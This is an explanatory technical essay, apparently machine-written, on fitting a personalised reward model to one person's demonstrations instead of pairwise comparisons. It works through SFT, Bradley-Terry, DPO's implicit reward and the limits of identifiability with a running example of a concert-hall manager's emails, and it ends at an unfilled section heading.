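# Learning customised preference models from demonstrations instead of pairwise comparisons

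## What a customised preference model is and how one is usually trained

A customised preference model is a reward model fitted to the taste of one person, group or field of work. It takes a prompt and a language model's response and returns a number, which should be higher the better the response matches that taste. Developers use reward models to train chatbots and to pick the best of several answers, and they usually fit them to the pooled judgements of many people. Fitting one to a single person is harder, mostly because one person supplies so little data.

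The training data are usually comparisons, in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. The other option is demonstrations, which are responses that the person wrote, corrected or supplied as examples of what they want. Suppose an imaginary user, Ruth, runs the bookings of a small concert hall and wants a language model to draft her emails the way she would. She has six emails that she wrote herself, all short, with the answer in the first line. These are six demonstrations, and she has no comparisons. The standard methods assume many comparisons, but most of their mathematics also applies to her case.

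### Policies and supervised fine-tuning

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and before each token it assigns a probability to everything that could come next. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of these:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{j} \pi(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$$

where $y_{<j}$ stands for the tokens already written. Seen as a distribution over possible responses, the model is a policy, a word that comes from reinforcement learning.

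Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest way to use a demonstration. It trains the policy to make the demonstrated response more probable by minimising the loss $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$. Suppose one of Ruth's replies begins with three tokens to which the policy gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9. Their product is 0.09, so the loss on these tokens is 2.41. If training raises the middle probability to 0.6, the product rises to 0.27 and the loss falls to 1.31. SFT consists of repeating this process over every token of every demonstration.

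Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, identify SFT with behavioural cloning, the oldest form of imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert's choices from a fixed record. They also show that minimising the SFT loss amounts to minimising the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the demonstrator's distribution to the policy's. KL divergence is an average log ratio of two distributions and equals zero only when they agree. In this direction, it penalises the policy heavily for giving low probability to something the demonstrator writes, but only lightly for giving probability to something the demonstrator wouldn't write. A policy that cannot match Ruth exactly will therefore tend to give some probability to everything she might send, and also to some things she wouldn't.

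### Scoring responses from comparisons

Models trained by SFT alone usually do worse than models that are then trained against a reward. Zeng and colleagues attribute this partly to exploration, because a policy trained to raise a score can find responses better than any in the demonstrations. The usual pipeline, described in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), therefore follows SFT with reward training. Developers sample pairs of answers from the SFT model, have people choose between them, fit a reward model to the choices, and train the policy to earn a high reward. The reward model is normally a language model with one extra layer on top that turns its internal state into a single number.

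To get from choices to numbers, the pipeline needs an assumption about how scores produce choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, in which the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference of their scores:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

Suppose a reward model scores one draft of an email 1.2 and another 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and $\sigma(0.8)$ is 0.69, so the model predicts a 69% chance that the person picks the first draft. The ranking loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. If they picked the first draft, the loss is 0.37 and training widens the gap between the scores a little. If they picked the second, the loss is 1.17 and training narrows the gap, with a gradient more than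 twice as large.

This model uses only the difference between scores, so scores of 11.2 and 10.4 would have given the same prediction, and a comparison never reveals whether both drafts were good or both were bad. One derivation, given by Zeng and colleagues, assumes that a person perceives each response's true score plus some random noise and picks whichever looks higher. On this account, the 31% of cases in which the weaker draft wins are mistakes. That is a reasonable description of one person's inconsistent judgements, but a poor description of two people who want different things.

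### From a reward to a policy, and back again

With a reward model in hand, the obvious move is to train the policy for the highest reward it can get. Done without restraint this goes wrong, since the policy drifts to responses unlike any the reward model saw in training, where its scores mean little. So the standard objective subtracts a penalty for leaving a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the policy as it stood after SFT:

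$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how dear the straying is (many papers write $\beta$). This problem has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Writing out the divergence, dividing by $-\alpha$ and so turning the maximum into a minimum gives

$$\min_{\pi}\; \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\alpha}\right]$$

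The term $r/\alpha$ is the logarithm of $\exp(r/\alpha)$, so it can move inside the other logarithm, where it multiplies the reference probability. The product $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\alpha)$ doesn't sum to one over all responses. Call its sum $Z(x)$ and divide by it, and the result is a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \exp\big(r(x,y)/\alpha\big)\;\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

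The quantity to minimise is now $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The policy does not affect $Z(x)$, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, the reference model with each response's probability scaled by the exponential of its reward.

Suppose the reference model can write only two drafts, with rewards of 1.2 and 0.4, and writes the better one 10% of the time. The optimal policy writes the better one 20% of the time with $\alpha = 1$ and 99.7% of the time with $\alpha = 0.1$. The same small reward advantage can therefore leave a good but unusual response rare or make it almost certain, depending on $\alpha$, which has nothing to do with anyone's preferences.

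Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula round. Solved for the reward, it becomes

$$r(x,y) = \alpha \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \alpha \log Z(x)$$

The first term on the right, the implicit reward, is $\alpha$ times the log of the ratio between a response's probability under the trained policy and its probability under the reference model. The second term can't be computed in practice because it needs a sum over every possible response, but it is the same for all responses to one prompt, so it cancels when their rewards are subtracted. In the example with $\alpha = 1$, the better draft's probability rose from 10% to just under 20%, an implicit reward of 0.68, and the worse draft's fell from 90% to about 80%, an implicit reward of −0.12. Neither reward matches the draft's original score, but the difference between them is still 0.80.

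Since Bradley-Terry uses only differences, the implicit reward can go straight into the ranking loss. That gives direct preference optimisation (DPO), with $y_w$ for the response the person chose and $y_l$ for the one they rejected:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\alpha \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \alpha \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

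Training on this loss raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, and gives the most weight to pairs that the implicit reward currently ranks wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues removed that weighting, the model could degenerate. With it, DPO, which needs no separate reward model, matched or beat reinforcement learning on their summarisation and dialogue tasks, using models of up to 6 billion parameters.

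Any trained policy can also score responses, which is useful for building a customised preference model. The score compares the probability the policy gives a response with the probability the reference model gives it. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every reward function has an equivalent of this form, differing only by a constant for each prompt, provided the reference model gives every response some probability. The formula also produces scores from a policy that was never trained on comparisons, such as one fine-tuned on Ruth's six emails. Those scores are a reward for which that policy would be optimal, but whether Ruth would agree with them is an empirical question.

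### General and customised preferences

*Everyone Deserves a Reward* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2023) calls preferences general when they reflect values that people share, such as wanting responses to be helpful and harmless. It calls them customised when they belong to a subgroup or a particular situation. For example, someone who asks about the most valuable movies during a film seminar may want an answer about acting and cinematography, but the same person may want box-office figures at a business meeting.

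In Ruth's more ordinary case, the prompt is to write an email telling a string quartet that their rehearsal has moved to Thursday. Ruth wants two sentences, while her colleague Tomas wants a greeting, the reason for the change and an apology. Both emails are helpful and harmless, so general preferences don't favour either one.

If their judgements are pooled with other people's, and half side with Ruth and half with Tomas, the ranking loss is lowest when the two emails get the same score. The reward model then predicts 50% for everybody, although each person has a firm and predictable opinion. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, describe the same problem with one user who likes formal answers and another who likes casual ones. If four people in five side with Tomas, the best-fitting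 score gap is 1.39 in favour of the long email, and the model is wrong about Ruth every time. The Bradley-Terry model treats her preference as noise. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) points out that a single fit treats differences between users as scatter around a ranking on which they all agree.

Pooling also discards information about how strongly people hold their preferences. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a pooled Bradley-Terry model, fitted to unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by their average chance of beating another option. The paper gives the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant,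 an American aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users gain one unit of benefit from dropping the subject and 20% lose ten, the average user is worse off by 1.2 units, yet 80% of the comparisons favour dropping it.

More pooled data won't undo this. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a 2026 survey of preference learning, reports a proof by Qin and colleagues that the mixture of tastes behind a set of choices cannot be identified from pairwise choices alone, only from rankings of three or more responses. Pairwise data therefore has to include a record of who made each choice.

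How much pooling reduces accuracy for real people is less clear than the argument suggests. Lee and colleagues tested reward models on PRISM, a dataset of individual people's feedback on chatbot conversations, with an average of 5.7 conversations per person. The pooled model predicted 60.1% of choices correctly and their personalised model 61.8%. On a benchmark of simulated users with very diverse tastes, the pooled model scored 90.4% and theirs 95.3%, but the four older personalised methods they compared all scored below the pooled model. These figures come from the winning method's own developers, who used a small language model of 0.6 billion parameters. Still, the PRISM result suggests that knowing who made each judgement helps little when each person has made only a few.

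### What comparisons cost one person

The remedy would be to collect enough comparisons from Ruth alone. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) consider this often infeasible, because a separate model for each user typically needs thousands of data points from that user. To study individual judgement in *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) recruited trained annotators, who made 100 or 200 comparisons each. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), where the responses were hard to judge, a plain choice between two of them took 419 seconds. A thousand such choices would take 116 hours. Choosing between short emails should go faster, but even at a minute each, a thousand choices would take Ruth about 17 hours. Shenfeld and colleagues cut the number to between 10 and 20 questions by reusing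 what the model had learned from other users' comparisons, which helps only where those comparisons exist.

Many of those hours would teach the model little. If neither of two drafts sounds like Ruth, her choice between them shows only which is closer to her style. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (2024) reports a test of this for one user, comparing DITTO, a method trained on four demonstrations, with DPO trained on up to 500 comparisons. When the pairs came from the unadapted model, even 500 comparisons did not improve DPO's results against DITTO, because the sampled responses were too far from what the user had demonstrated. When the pairs came from a model already fine-tuned on the demonstrations, DPO still needed more than 500 comparisons to match DITTO. One user is weak evidence for how many comparisons a demonstration is worth, but the explanation is plausible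 and would apply to Ruth.

Demonstrations take Ruth almost no extra work, because she wrote her emails to do her job and will write or correct a few more next week for the same reason. Every comparison is extra work for her. Rafailov and colleagues say that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, and Zeng and colleagues say that SFT data typically cost more than preference data, but both are describing datasets for general training, where a developer pays people to write thousands of good answers from scratch. They are surely right about that case, since choosing between two emails is quicker than composing one. Demonstrations also lose their advantage for someone who has no writing to hand, or whose old emails aren't what they want from now on.

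### Three things that researchers call imitation

Papers on learning from demonstrations use the word "imitation" for procedures that take different data and produce different things.

The most common meaning is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Training on Ruth's six emails produces a policy that writes more like her. The training uses no comparisons, explicit scores or examples of bad emails.

Cheng and colleagues mean something else by imitation learning. They train a reward model on comparisons and add the SFT loss on the preferred response as a second term:

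$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ranking}} + \mu\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}}$$

Here $\mu$ sets the weight of the imitation loss, and the two terms share one underlying language model with two outputs, a score and a next-token prediction. The result is a scorer that need never be used to generate text. Training it still requires comparisons, which Cheng and colleagues built by having ChatGPT answer each question in the style of several fields of work. Ruth could not use this procedure as it stands, because she has no rejected responses to complete the pairs.

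A third group of methods generates the losing half of each pair. The policy drafts an answer to a prompt that Ruth has already answered, and training treats her email as the winner and the draft as the loser. SPIN (self-play fine-tuning), which Zeng and colleagues present in their tutorial, does this in rounds. Its loss has the form of the DPO loss, with the demonstration as the chosen response, a fresh sample from the current policy as the rejected one, and the policy from the previous round as the reference model. DITTO also contrasts demonstrations with the model's own output. These methods yield a policy and, through the log ratio, an implicit reward. They get their comparisons by assuming, without asking Ruth, that she would always prefer her own email to the draft.

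Results for one meaning of a term don't necessarily hold for another. Cheng and colleagues report that imitation learning helps a customised reward model retain general preferences. Imitation learning there is an extra loss term in a model trained on thousands of comparisons, so the finding gives no reason to expect that fine-tuning a chatbot on six emails will leave its general behaviour intact.

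## What a demonstration reveals about a preference and what it leaves open

Any method that learns from Ruth's six emails rests on an assumption about why she wrote them as she did. The usual assumption is that an email is a choice. When Ruth sends a two-sentence reply, she passes over every other reply she could have sent, and that is evidence of her taste. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), by Jeon, Milli and Dragan, uses this idea to put demonstrations and comparisons into one formula. A person faces a set $C$ of options and picks each with a probability that grows exponentially with its reward:

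$$P(y \mid x, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(x,y))}{\sum_{y' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(x,y'))}$$

$C$ contains two responses in a comparison and every possible response in a demonstration. $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the best option, and at $\beta = 0$ they choose at random. For a comparison with $\beta = 1$, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes the limit in which $\beta$ grows without bound. In that limit, a demonstration implies that the person prefers it to every alternative, so one email would be as informative as an enormous number of comparisons. But nobody writes that reliably, and Ruth might answer the same question differently on another day. Her email is therefore only evidence that she tends to prefer replies like it.

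### Supervised fine-tuning as reward learning

The optimal policy $\pi^*$ of the standard objective has the same form as this formula, except that $1/\alpha$ replaces $\beta$ and each response is weighted by its probability under the reference model. If Ruth writes like $\pi^*$, inferring her reward means finding the $r$ that makes her emails most probable. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) poses the problem this way, with an outer search over rewards and an inner search for the best policy under each.

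In principle, given unlimited demonstrations and a flexible enough model, plain SFT already yields a policy whose implicit reward is Ruth's own, up to a constant for each prompt. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) explains that rewards and policies correspond one to one, apart from that constant. A search over rewards therefore covers the same candidates as a search over policies. Both searches score candidates by the probability they give Ruth's emails, so they reach the same result, and the search over policies is SFT. SFT matches the demonstrator's distribution, and *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, 2024) shows that this holds for whole responses as well as for single tokens.

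Training against the model's own drafts doesn't add information about Ruth either. Swamy and colleagues prove that a linear variant of SPIN, the self-play method, makes exactly the same updates as SFT on average. The extra term lowers the probability of whatever the policy samples, but its average effect is zero because probabilities must sum to one. SPIN's usual loss gives different updates, but its losing responses still come from the model.

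### How much a few emails pin down

Imagine that every reply is either terse or long. The reference model writes the terse one 40% of the time and Ruth writes it 80% of the time. The reward gap between them is

$$r_{\text{terse}} - r_{\text{long}} = \alpha\left(\ln\frac{0.8}{0.4} - \ln\frac{0.2}{0.6}\right) = \alpha \ln 6 \approx 1.79\,\alpha$$

The emails don't determine $\alpha$, since doubling both $\alpha$ and the reward leaves Ruth's behaviour unchanged. Ranking drafts is unaffected because it requires only the sign of the reward gap, but predicting her comparisons also requires the gap's size, which depends on $\alpha$. The Bradley-Terry model predicts that she would choose the terse reply 86% of the time if $\alpha = 1$, but only 54% if $\alpha = 0.1$. Predicting her comparisons from her emails therefore requires an assumption about how consistent she is when writing and when comparing.

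The inferred preference also depends on the reference model. If that model already wrote tersely 80% of the time, the same emails would imply no preference. If it did so 95% of the time, they would imply that Ruth prefers long replies, by $1.56\,\alpha$. The formula uses the reference model to represent how Ruth would write if she had no preference, and there is little reason to think she would then write like a chatbot.

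All of this assumes the 80% is known. If Ruth supplies five emails and four are terse, the best estimate is 80%, but a standard 95% confidence interval for her true rate runs from 28% to 99.5%. The reward gap then runs from $-0.5\,\alpha$ to $5.7\,\alpha$, so five emails are too few to tell which reply she prefers. With 80 terse emails out of 100, the range is $1.3\,\alpha$ to $2.3\,\alpha$.

Her six actual emails are all short, so the most probable rate is 100%, which implies an infinite reward gap. The interval for the gap starts at $0.57\,\alpha$ and has no upper limit, so the gap that SFT produces depends largely on when the developer stops training. Real emails also differ in many more ways than length, and six examples have to cover all of them.

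*From Demonstrations to Rewards* gives a general bound on the error from having few demonstrations. It concerns the average log probability that the optimal policy for a given reward assigns to the person's responses. If rewards lie between 0 and $C_r$, and the reference model's log probabilities never fall below $C_p$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the estimate from $n$ demonstrations is within

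$$(C_r - C_p)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true value. Halving the bound takes four times as many demonstrations. For six emails at 95% confidence, the square root is 0.55. An email of 60 tokens, each with a typical probability of 0.3, has a log probability of about −72, so the bound is at least 40. That is more than half the size of the quantity being estimated. Actual errors may be far smaller, since this is a worst case, but the bound guarantees nothing useful to someone with six emails.

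### What more emails cannot settle

A larger archive would narrow these ranges, but some questions would stay open however many emails Ruth supplied. For example, suppose she has never sent either of two replies, one a sentence too long and the other rude. The probability of her actual emails depends on these two only through the sum $Z(x)$, so a reward that ranks the rude reply above the long one fits exactly as well as one that ranks it below, provided the sum stays the same. A fine-tuned policy will still score both, but their order depends on how the network happens to generalise. Most of the drafts a scorer has to rank are also replies Ruth never sent, because the model wrote them. One comparison between the long reply and the rude one would be direct evidence of which she prefers.

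Zeng and colleagues note a related limitation in their tutorial, which is that the calculation assumes all available responses are known. Ruth may never have thought of attaching a map to the stage door, but the formula treats the absence of a map from her emails as evidence against her wanting one.

A perfectly consistent writer would reveal even less. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), an early statement of the problem, assumes a demonstrator who always acts optimally. That person's emails show which reply is best but not by how much. A reward of zero for every reply also fits the emails, since all replies are then equally good. The noisy formula avoids this because we can use it to estimate the size of a preference from how often the person departs from it, so Ruth's one long email in five is useful data.

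Which of these gaps matter depends on what the reward is for. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general test. They group together all rewards that would produce the same data, because no amount of that data can separate them. The ambiguity is harmless if every reward in a group gives the same result in the intended use. The constant that SFT leaves open for each prompt is harmless when a scorer picks the best of several drafts of one email, because every draft gets the same constant. It matters if Ruth wants the scorer to flag the worst drafts in a day's correspondence, because a low score might reflect the prompt rather than the draft.

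Scores for single words are also ambiguous. One can raise the score of an opening line by any amount and lower the score of the rest by the same amount, a change that Skalse and colleagues call potential shaping. Each email's total stays the same, apart from a constant for the prompt. We therefore can't tell from Ruth's emails whether she cares about the opening or the rest, even though an SFT policy yields a number for every token.

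### Writing and judging

People can often recognise a good reply that they couldn't have written. Suppose Ruth admires refusals that are both brief and warm, but finds them hard to write. She writes one 2% of the time, compared with 10% for the reference model, and writes a plain terse reply 80% of the time, compared with the model's 40%. The formula then puts the terse reply ahead by $\alpha \ln 10$, or $2.3\,\alpha$, although she would choose the warm one whenever she saw the two together. Her emails look the same whether she dislikes a kind of reply or merely can't produce it. Comparisons separate the two cases because she can choose a reply without being able to write it. Methods that extrapolate beyond the demonstrator try to separate them without asking her for comparisons.

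*Inverse-RLignment* (2024) compared SFT on demonstrations with DPO on pairwise comparisons in two tasks. It scored the results with reward models that stood in for the true preference, and called the policies trained on demonstrations promising. Those reward models can't show what one person would have chosen but couldn't write, so we can learn little from the result about Ruth's refusals.

The difference between judging and writing also bears on whether to learn a reward before training the policy. If SFT already recovers the reward, a separate reward model looks redundant. Swamy and colleagues prove that it is under ideal conditions, but in experiments they found an advantage to using one. They trained some models directly on comparisons of summaries with DPO. For the others, they fitted a reward model to the same comparisons, sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the policy, and ran DPO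 on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. With GPT-4o as judge, the policies trained through a reward model had a win rate 10 to 12 points higher, and this lead stayed roughly constant with less data.

A reward model can't contain more information than the comparisons it learned from. Swamy and colleagues suggest that the rule for judging a summary is simpler than the policy for writing one, so the rule is easier to learn, and reinforcement learning can then use it to find the policy. They credit Ng and Russell with the same argument for learning rewards from demonstrations instead of copying behaviour.

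Swamy and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the difference in difficulty between writing a summary and judging one. When the summaries were only two words long, so that writing one was about as easy as judging it, the advantage shrank to about one point at most. When quality was measured by word overlap with a human-written summary, the advantage disappeared, because a scorer would then need to contain that summary. These results fit the explanation well, though Swamy and colleagues claim only that they failed to refute it.

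Their experiments used only comparisons, so applying the result to demonstrations is an inference. The result suggests that a separate reward model would help if Ruth's taste comes down to a short rule, such as putting the answer in the first line and stopping after two sentences. If she mainly wants her own turns of phrase, her case is closer to the word-overlap test and SFT should do as well. In the same experiments, reward models also predicted held-out choices better than the implicit rewards of DPO policies trained on the same data, which is another reason to prefer a separate reward model. But the reward model would not learn that Ruth likes warm refusals, because it would have only her emails to learn from.

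### Writing for others

Ruth wants drafts that she can send as her own, so the emails she writes are close to what she wants from the model. This would not hold if she asked the same model to explain a clause in a performer's contract, because how she writes to musicians is no guide to which explanations she finds clear. Similarly, Tomas might write long, apologetic emails but prefer to receive short ones. Demonstrations of how a person writes are therefore much stronger evidence of how a model should write on their behalf than of how it should write to them.

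Even Ruth's drafts may not show what she prefers. She may answer most emails on her phone between rehearsals and leave out a friendly line she would add if she had time. Economists use the term "revealed preference" for inferring what people want from what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider this approximation often acceptable but say it can go too far, since people who fail to reach a goal didn't necessarily want to fail.

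### Lapses that are not noise

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward and a planner, where the planner is whatever turns wants into actions, including haste, habit and error. An observer sees only the actions. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour, because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever the reward. For example, three different accounts predict Ruth's six emails perfectly. She may like short emails and write what she likes, she may have no preference and write short emails from habit, or she may hate short emails and reliably do what she likes least.

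Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that choosing the simplest account doesn't solve this problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, assuming a reasonable programming language. The habit account needs little beyond a description of the behaviour itself, so it is about as short as any account can be. A realistic account also has to specify when and how badly people err, so they conjecture that it is longer. Reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the program, so the account in which Ruth perversely writes what she hates is about as simple as the one in which she writes what she likes.

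They conclude that inferring preferences requires assumptions about what counts as rational, which observation alone can't supply. They don't consider the task hopeless, since people routinely judge what others want and often agree. One such assumption is the formula in which Ruth's choices follow reward with some random noise. It is a sensible starting point, but it treats every departure from her best reply as random, when people's mistakes are often systematic.

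A person's mistakes can change the preference that their demonstrations imply. The reference model mentions parking in half of its replies, and Ruth always means to mention it. If she forgets one time in five, her emails still imply a preference for mentioning it, with a reward gap of $\alpha \ln 4$. If she forgets four times in five, because she works from an old template without it, they imply an equally strong preference against it. Another hundred emails would only make the wrong answer look more certain. Showing her two drafts, one with the parking details and one without, would probably expose the mistake. The theorem also covers comparisons, since they are behaviour too, but a person reading two drafts side by side makes different mistakes from one typing a reply between rehearsals.

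### Learning from imperfect demonstrators

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, offer a method that doesn't treat mistakes as random noise. The developer declares, for each demonstrator $k$, a limit $\epsilon_k$ on how far that person falls short of the best possible behaviour. The method keeps every reward that is consistent with the limit:

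$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) - J_r(\pi_k) \le \epsilon_k$$

where $J_r(\pi)$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi$ under $r$. With several demonstrators, it keeps only the rewards that satisfy every limit, so each new demonstrator can shrink the set but never enlarge it. Kim and colleagues prove that the surviving rewards can be close to correct even if no demonstrator is good overall, provided their behaviour covers enough situations to rule out the wrong rewards.

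A constant reward satisfies every limit on how far demonstrators can fall short, because it scores all behavior equally. To avoid this, the method selects the reward that gives demonstrators the largest lead over a baseline known to be worse, such as the untuned language model.

Kim and colleagues tested this on a language model of 1.5 billion parameters, using arithmetic problems that required five tools: addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and powers. Each of five artificial demonstrators used one tool correctly and made wrong calls to the other four. The researchers measured how often the trained scorer ranked a correct solution above one with at most one error. Their method averaged 70%, rising from 64% with one demonstrator to 75% with all five. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which relies on the noisy-choice assumption, averaged 32%, worse than the 50% that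 a constant reward would get. Most demonstrators misuse any given tool, so a method that rewards common behaviour learns the errors. Ruth's missing parking details are a milder case of this problem.

This setting is much easier than Ruth's because arithmetic has right answers that all five demonstrators share. Adding Tomas's emails to Ruth's would mix two tastes and could rule out the correct reward for both. One could instead treat Ruth's hurried emails and her careful ones as coming from two demonstrators, with a looser limit for the hurried ones. Someone would still have to set the limits, and a limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the limits may be unknown in practice, and suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking the results on validation data.

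### Kinds of demonstration

Ruth could supply demonstrations in several ways, and each puts pressure on a different assumption.

She could write new replies to chosen prompts. She would know that they were examples and take care over them, which reduces lapses, and the prompts could cover situations that her old emails miss. The weak point is the assumption that she writes as well as she judges, since she has to write replies on request, including the refusals she finds difficult. Sun says that expert demonstrations are always of much higher quality than comparison data, which can be very noisy. He offers no experiment in support, and "always" is too strong for someone who judges replies better than she writes them.

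Ruth's sent folder may hold thousands of emails that she has already written. It also contains every hurried reply and outdated habit, and she wrote the emails for other people to read, so it is less safe to assume that her lapses are random or that she wants what she wrote. The original prompt also often leaves out what she knew. Ruth knew that the hall was already booked when she refused a request, but a model trained on the refusal alone may learn that she refuses such requests in general. It would help if she went through the folder and removed the emails she regrets, because the data would then also reflect her judgement of what she wrote.

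Edited drafts come with the text that Ruth rejected. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* treats a correction as a choice among possible changes to what the machine did, and *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* treats it as a local comparison in which the corrected version beats the original. Neither treats it as a free choice among all possible responses. If the model drafts 120 words and Ruth cuts them to 60, she prefers 60 words to 120, but she might have written 25 if she had started from nothing. Training on the edited email as an ordinary demonstration would teach the model to write 60. She may like the passages she left alone, or she may just not have bothered to fix them, which is a problem for any method that learns from edits.

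Zeng and colleagues note that developers sometimes use a large, well-trained language model as the expert that writes the demonstrations, as Cheng and colleagues did with ChatGPT. The demonstrator is then no longer the person whose preferences are being learned. Emails that a model writes as a concert-hall manager reflect the model's associations with that job, and they may be longer and more polite than anything Ruth would send. If she reads three of them and keeps one, she has made two comparisons, and the rejected emails are worth saving with the one she kept.

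## Adding an imitation loss to a customised reward model

A developer can start by downloading a reward model fitted to many people's comparisons, which already scores a clear email above a muddled one. If Ruth can supply some pairs that reflect her own taste, the developer can continue training the model on them. This training could damage general preferences that Ruth shares with nearly everyone, such as preferring an accurate reply to a false one. One proposed safeguard is to add an imitation loss (the SFT term) to the ranking loss.

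### When ranking teaches more than imitation

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) compared imitation with preference modelling before combining them. They fine-tuned language models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters using pairs of good and bad responses. Imitation used SFT on the good responses alone, while preference modelling used the ranking loss on the full pairs. They called preference modelling "binary discrimination" when answers were either right or wrong, and "ranked preference modelling" when answers lay on a scale of quality.

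Ranked preference modelling did much better than imitation, and its lead tended to grow with model size. The ranked tasks included judging summaries of short articles, with 64,000 training pairs labelled by human workers. Binary discrimination did about as well as imitation. In the largest binary test, the researchers took about 500,000 Python functions, had several models write attempts at each, and ran the functions' own tests to see which worked. They trained one model to imitate the working code and another to score working code above broken code. When each model ranked 100 new attempts per function, their top choices were correct about equally often.

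Askell and colleagues attribute the difference to what imitation has to leave out. When quality varies by degree, a developer who wants to imitate must either keep only the best examples, which leaves little data, or include many mediocre ones, which trains the model to produce mediocre answers. The ranking loss can learn from a pair of mediocre summaries because one is still better than the other. When answers are only right or wrong, every right answer is a good example, so imitation is at less of a disadvantage.

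The tie on binary tasks may not hold everywhere. The code models had already been trained on a lot of Python, which made imitation unusually strong, and the researchers note that experiments on maths problems with far fewer examples had favoured a trained checker. They also used a crude method to rank with an imitation model, taking the average log probability per token. Unlike the implicit reward, this doesn't subtract the log probability under the original model, so a stock phrase scores well because it is common. The implicit reward might have narrowed the gap on ranked tasks, but they didn't try it.

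Ruth might judge a draft anywhere from hopeless to nearly right, but her six emails only show what she considers best. This suggests that even a modest number of real comparisons would add information that imitation misses.

### Why the two losses were combined

Askell and colleagues added the imitation loss for a different reason, to reduce the number of comparisons they needed. They first trained a reward model on millions of pairs from public websites, where votes or reverted edits showed which text was better, and then fine-tuned it on a smaller set of comparisons. With the ranking loss alone, the first stage helped when there was very little fine-tuning data, but with more data it left the model worse than if they had skipped it. The imitation loss alone made almost no difference. Using both losses with equal weight consistently reduced the number of comparisons needed for fine-tuning.

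A reward model trained on the ranking loss alone may learn shallow cues, such as length or word frequency, that predict votes on one website but fail elsewhere. A model that must also predict the text has to keep richer information about it in the layers that the two tasks share. This is a hypothesis, but it gives a reason to expect the imitation loss to protect what a reward model has learned.

They also found that the first stage helped customisation more when they weakened its rankings. They trained the model to prefer A labelled as good to A labelled as bad, and B labelled as bad to B labelled as good, instead of training it on "A is better than B". Compared with training on the original rankings, this raised accuracy after fine-tuning by about 5 points on average with 500 pairs, and by about 2 points with 5,000.

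Their explanation is that the model has to unlearn a fixed ranking when the next task ranks things differently. They tested this with a toy experiment in which a model first learned a scrambled version of an arbitrary order of 676 symbols, then the order itself. The more scrambled the first order, the more examples the model needed to learn the second, and past a certain point it would have done better without the first stage. General reward training should therefore help Ruth least where her taste contradicts the majority's, for example if most people prefer longer emails than she does.

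### Customised pairs from four invented professionals

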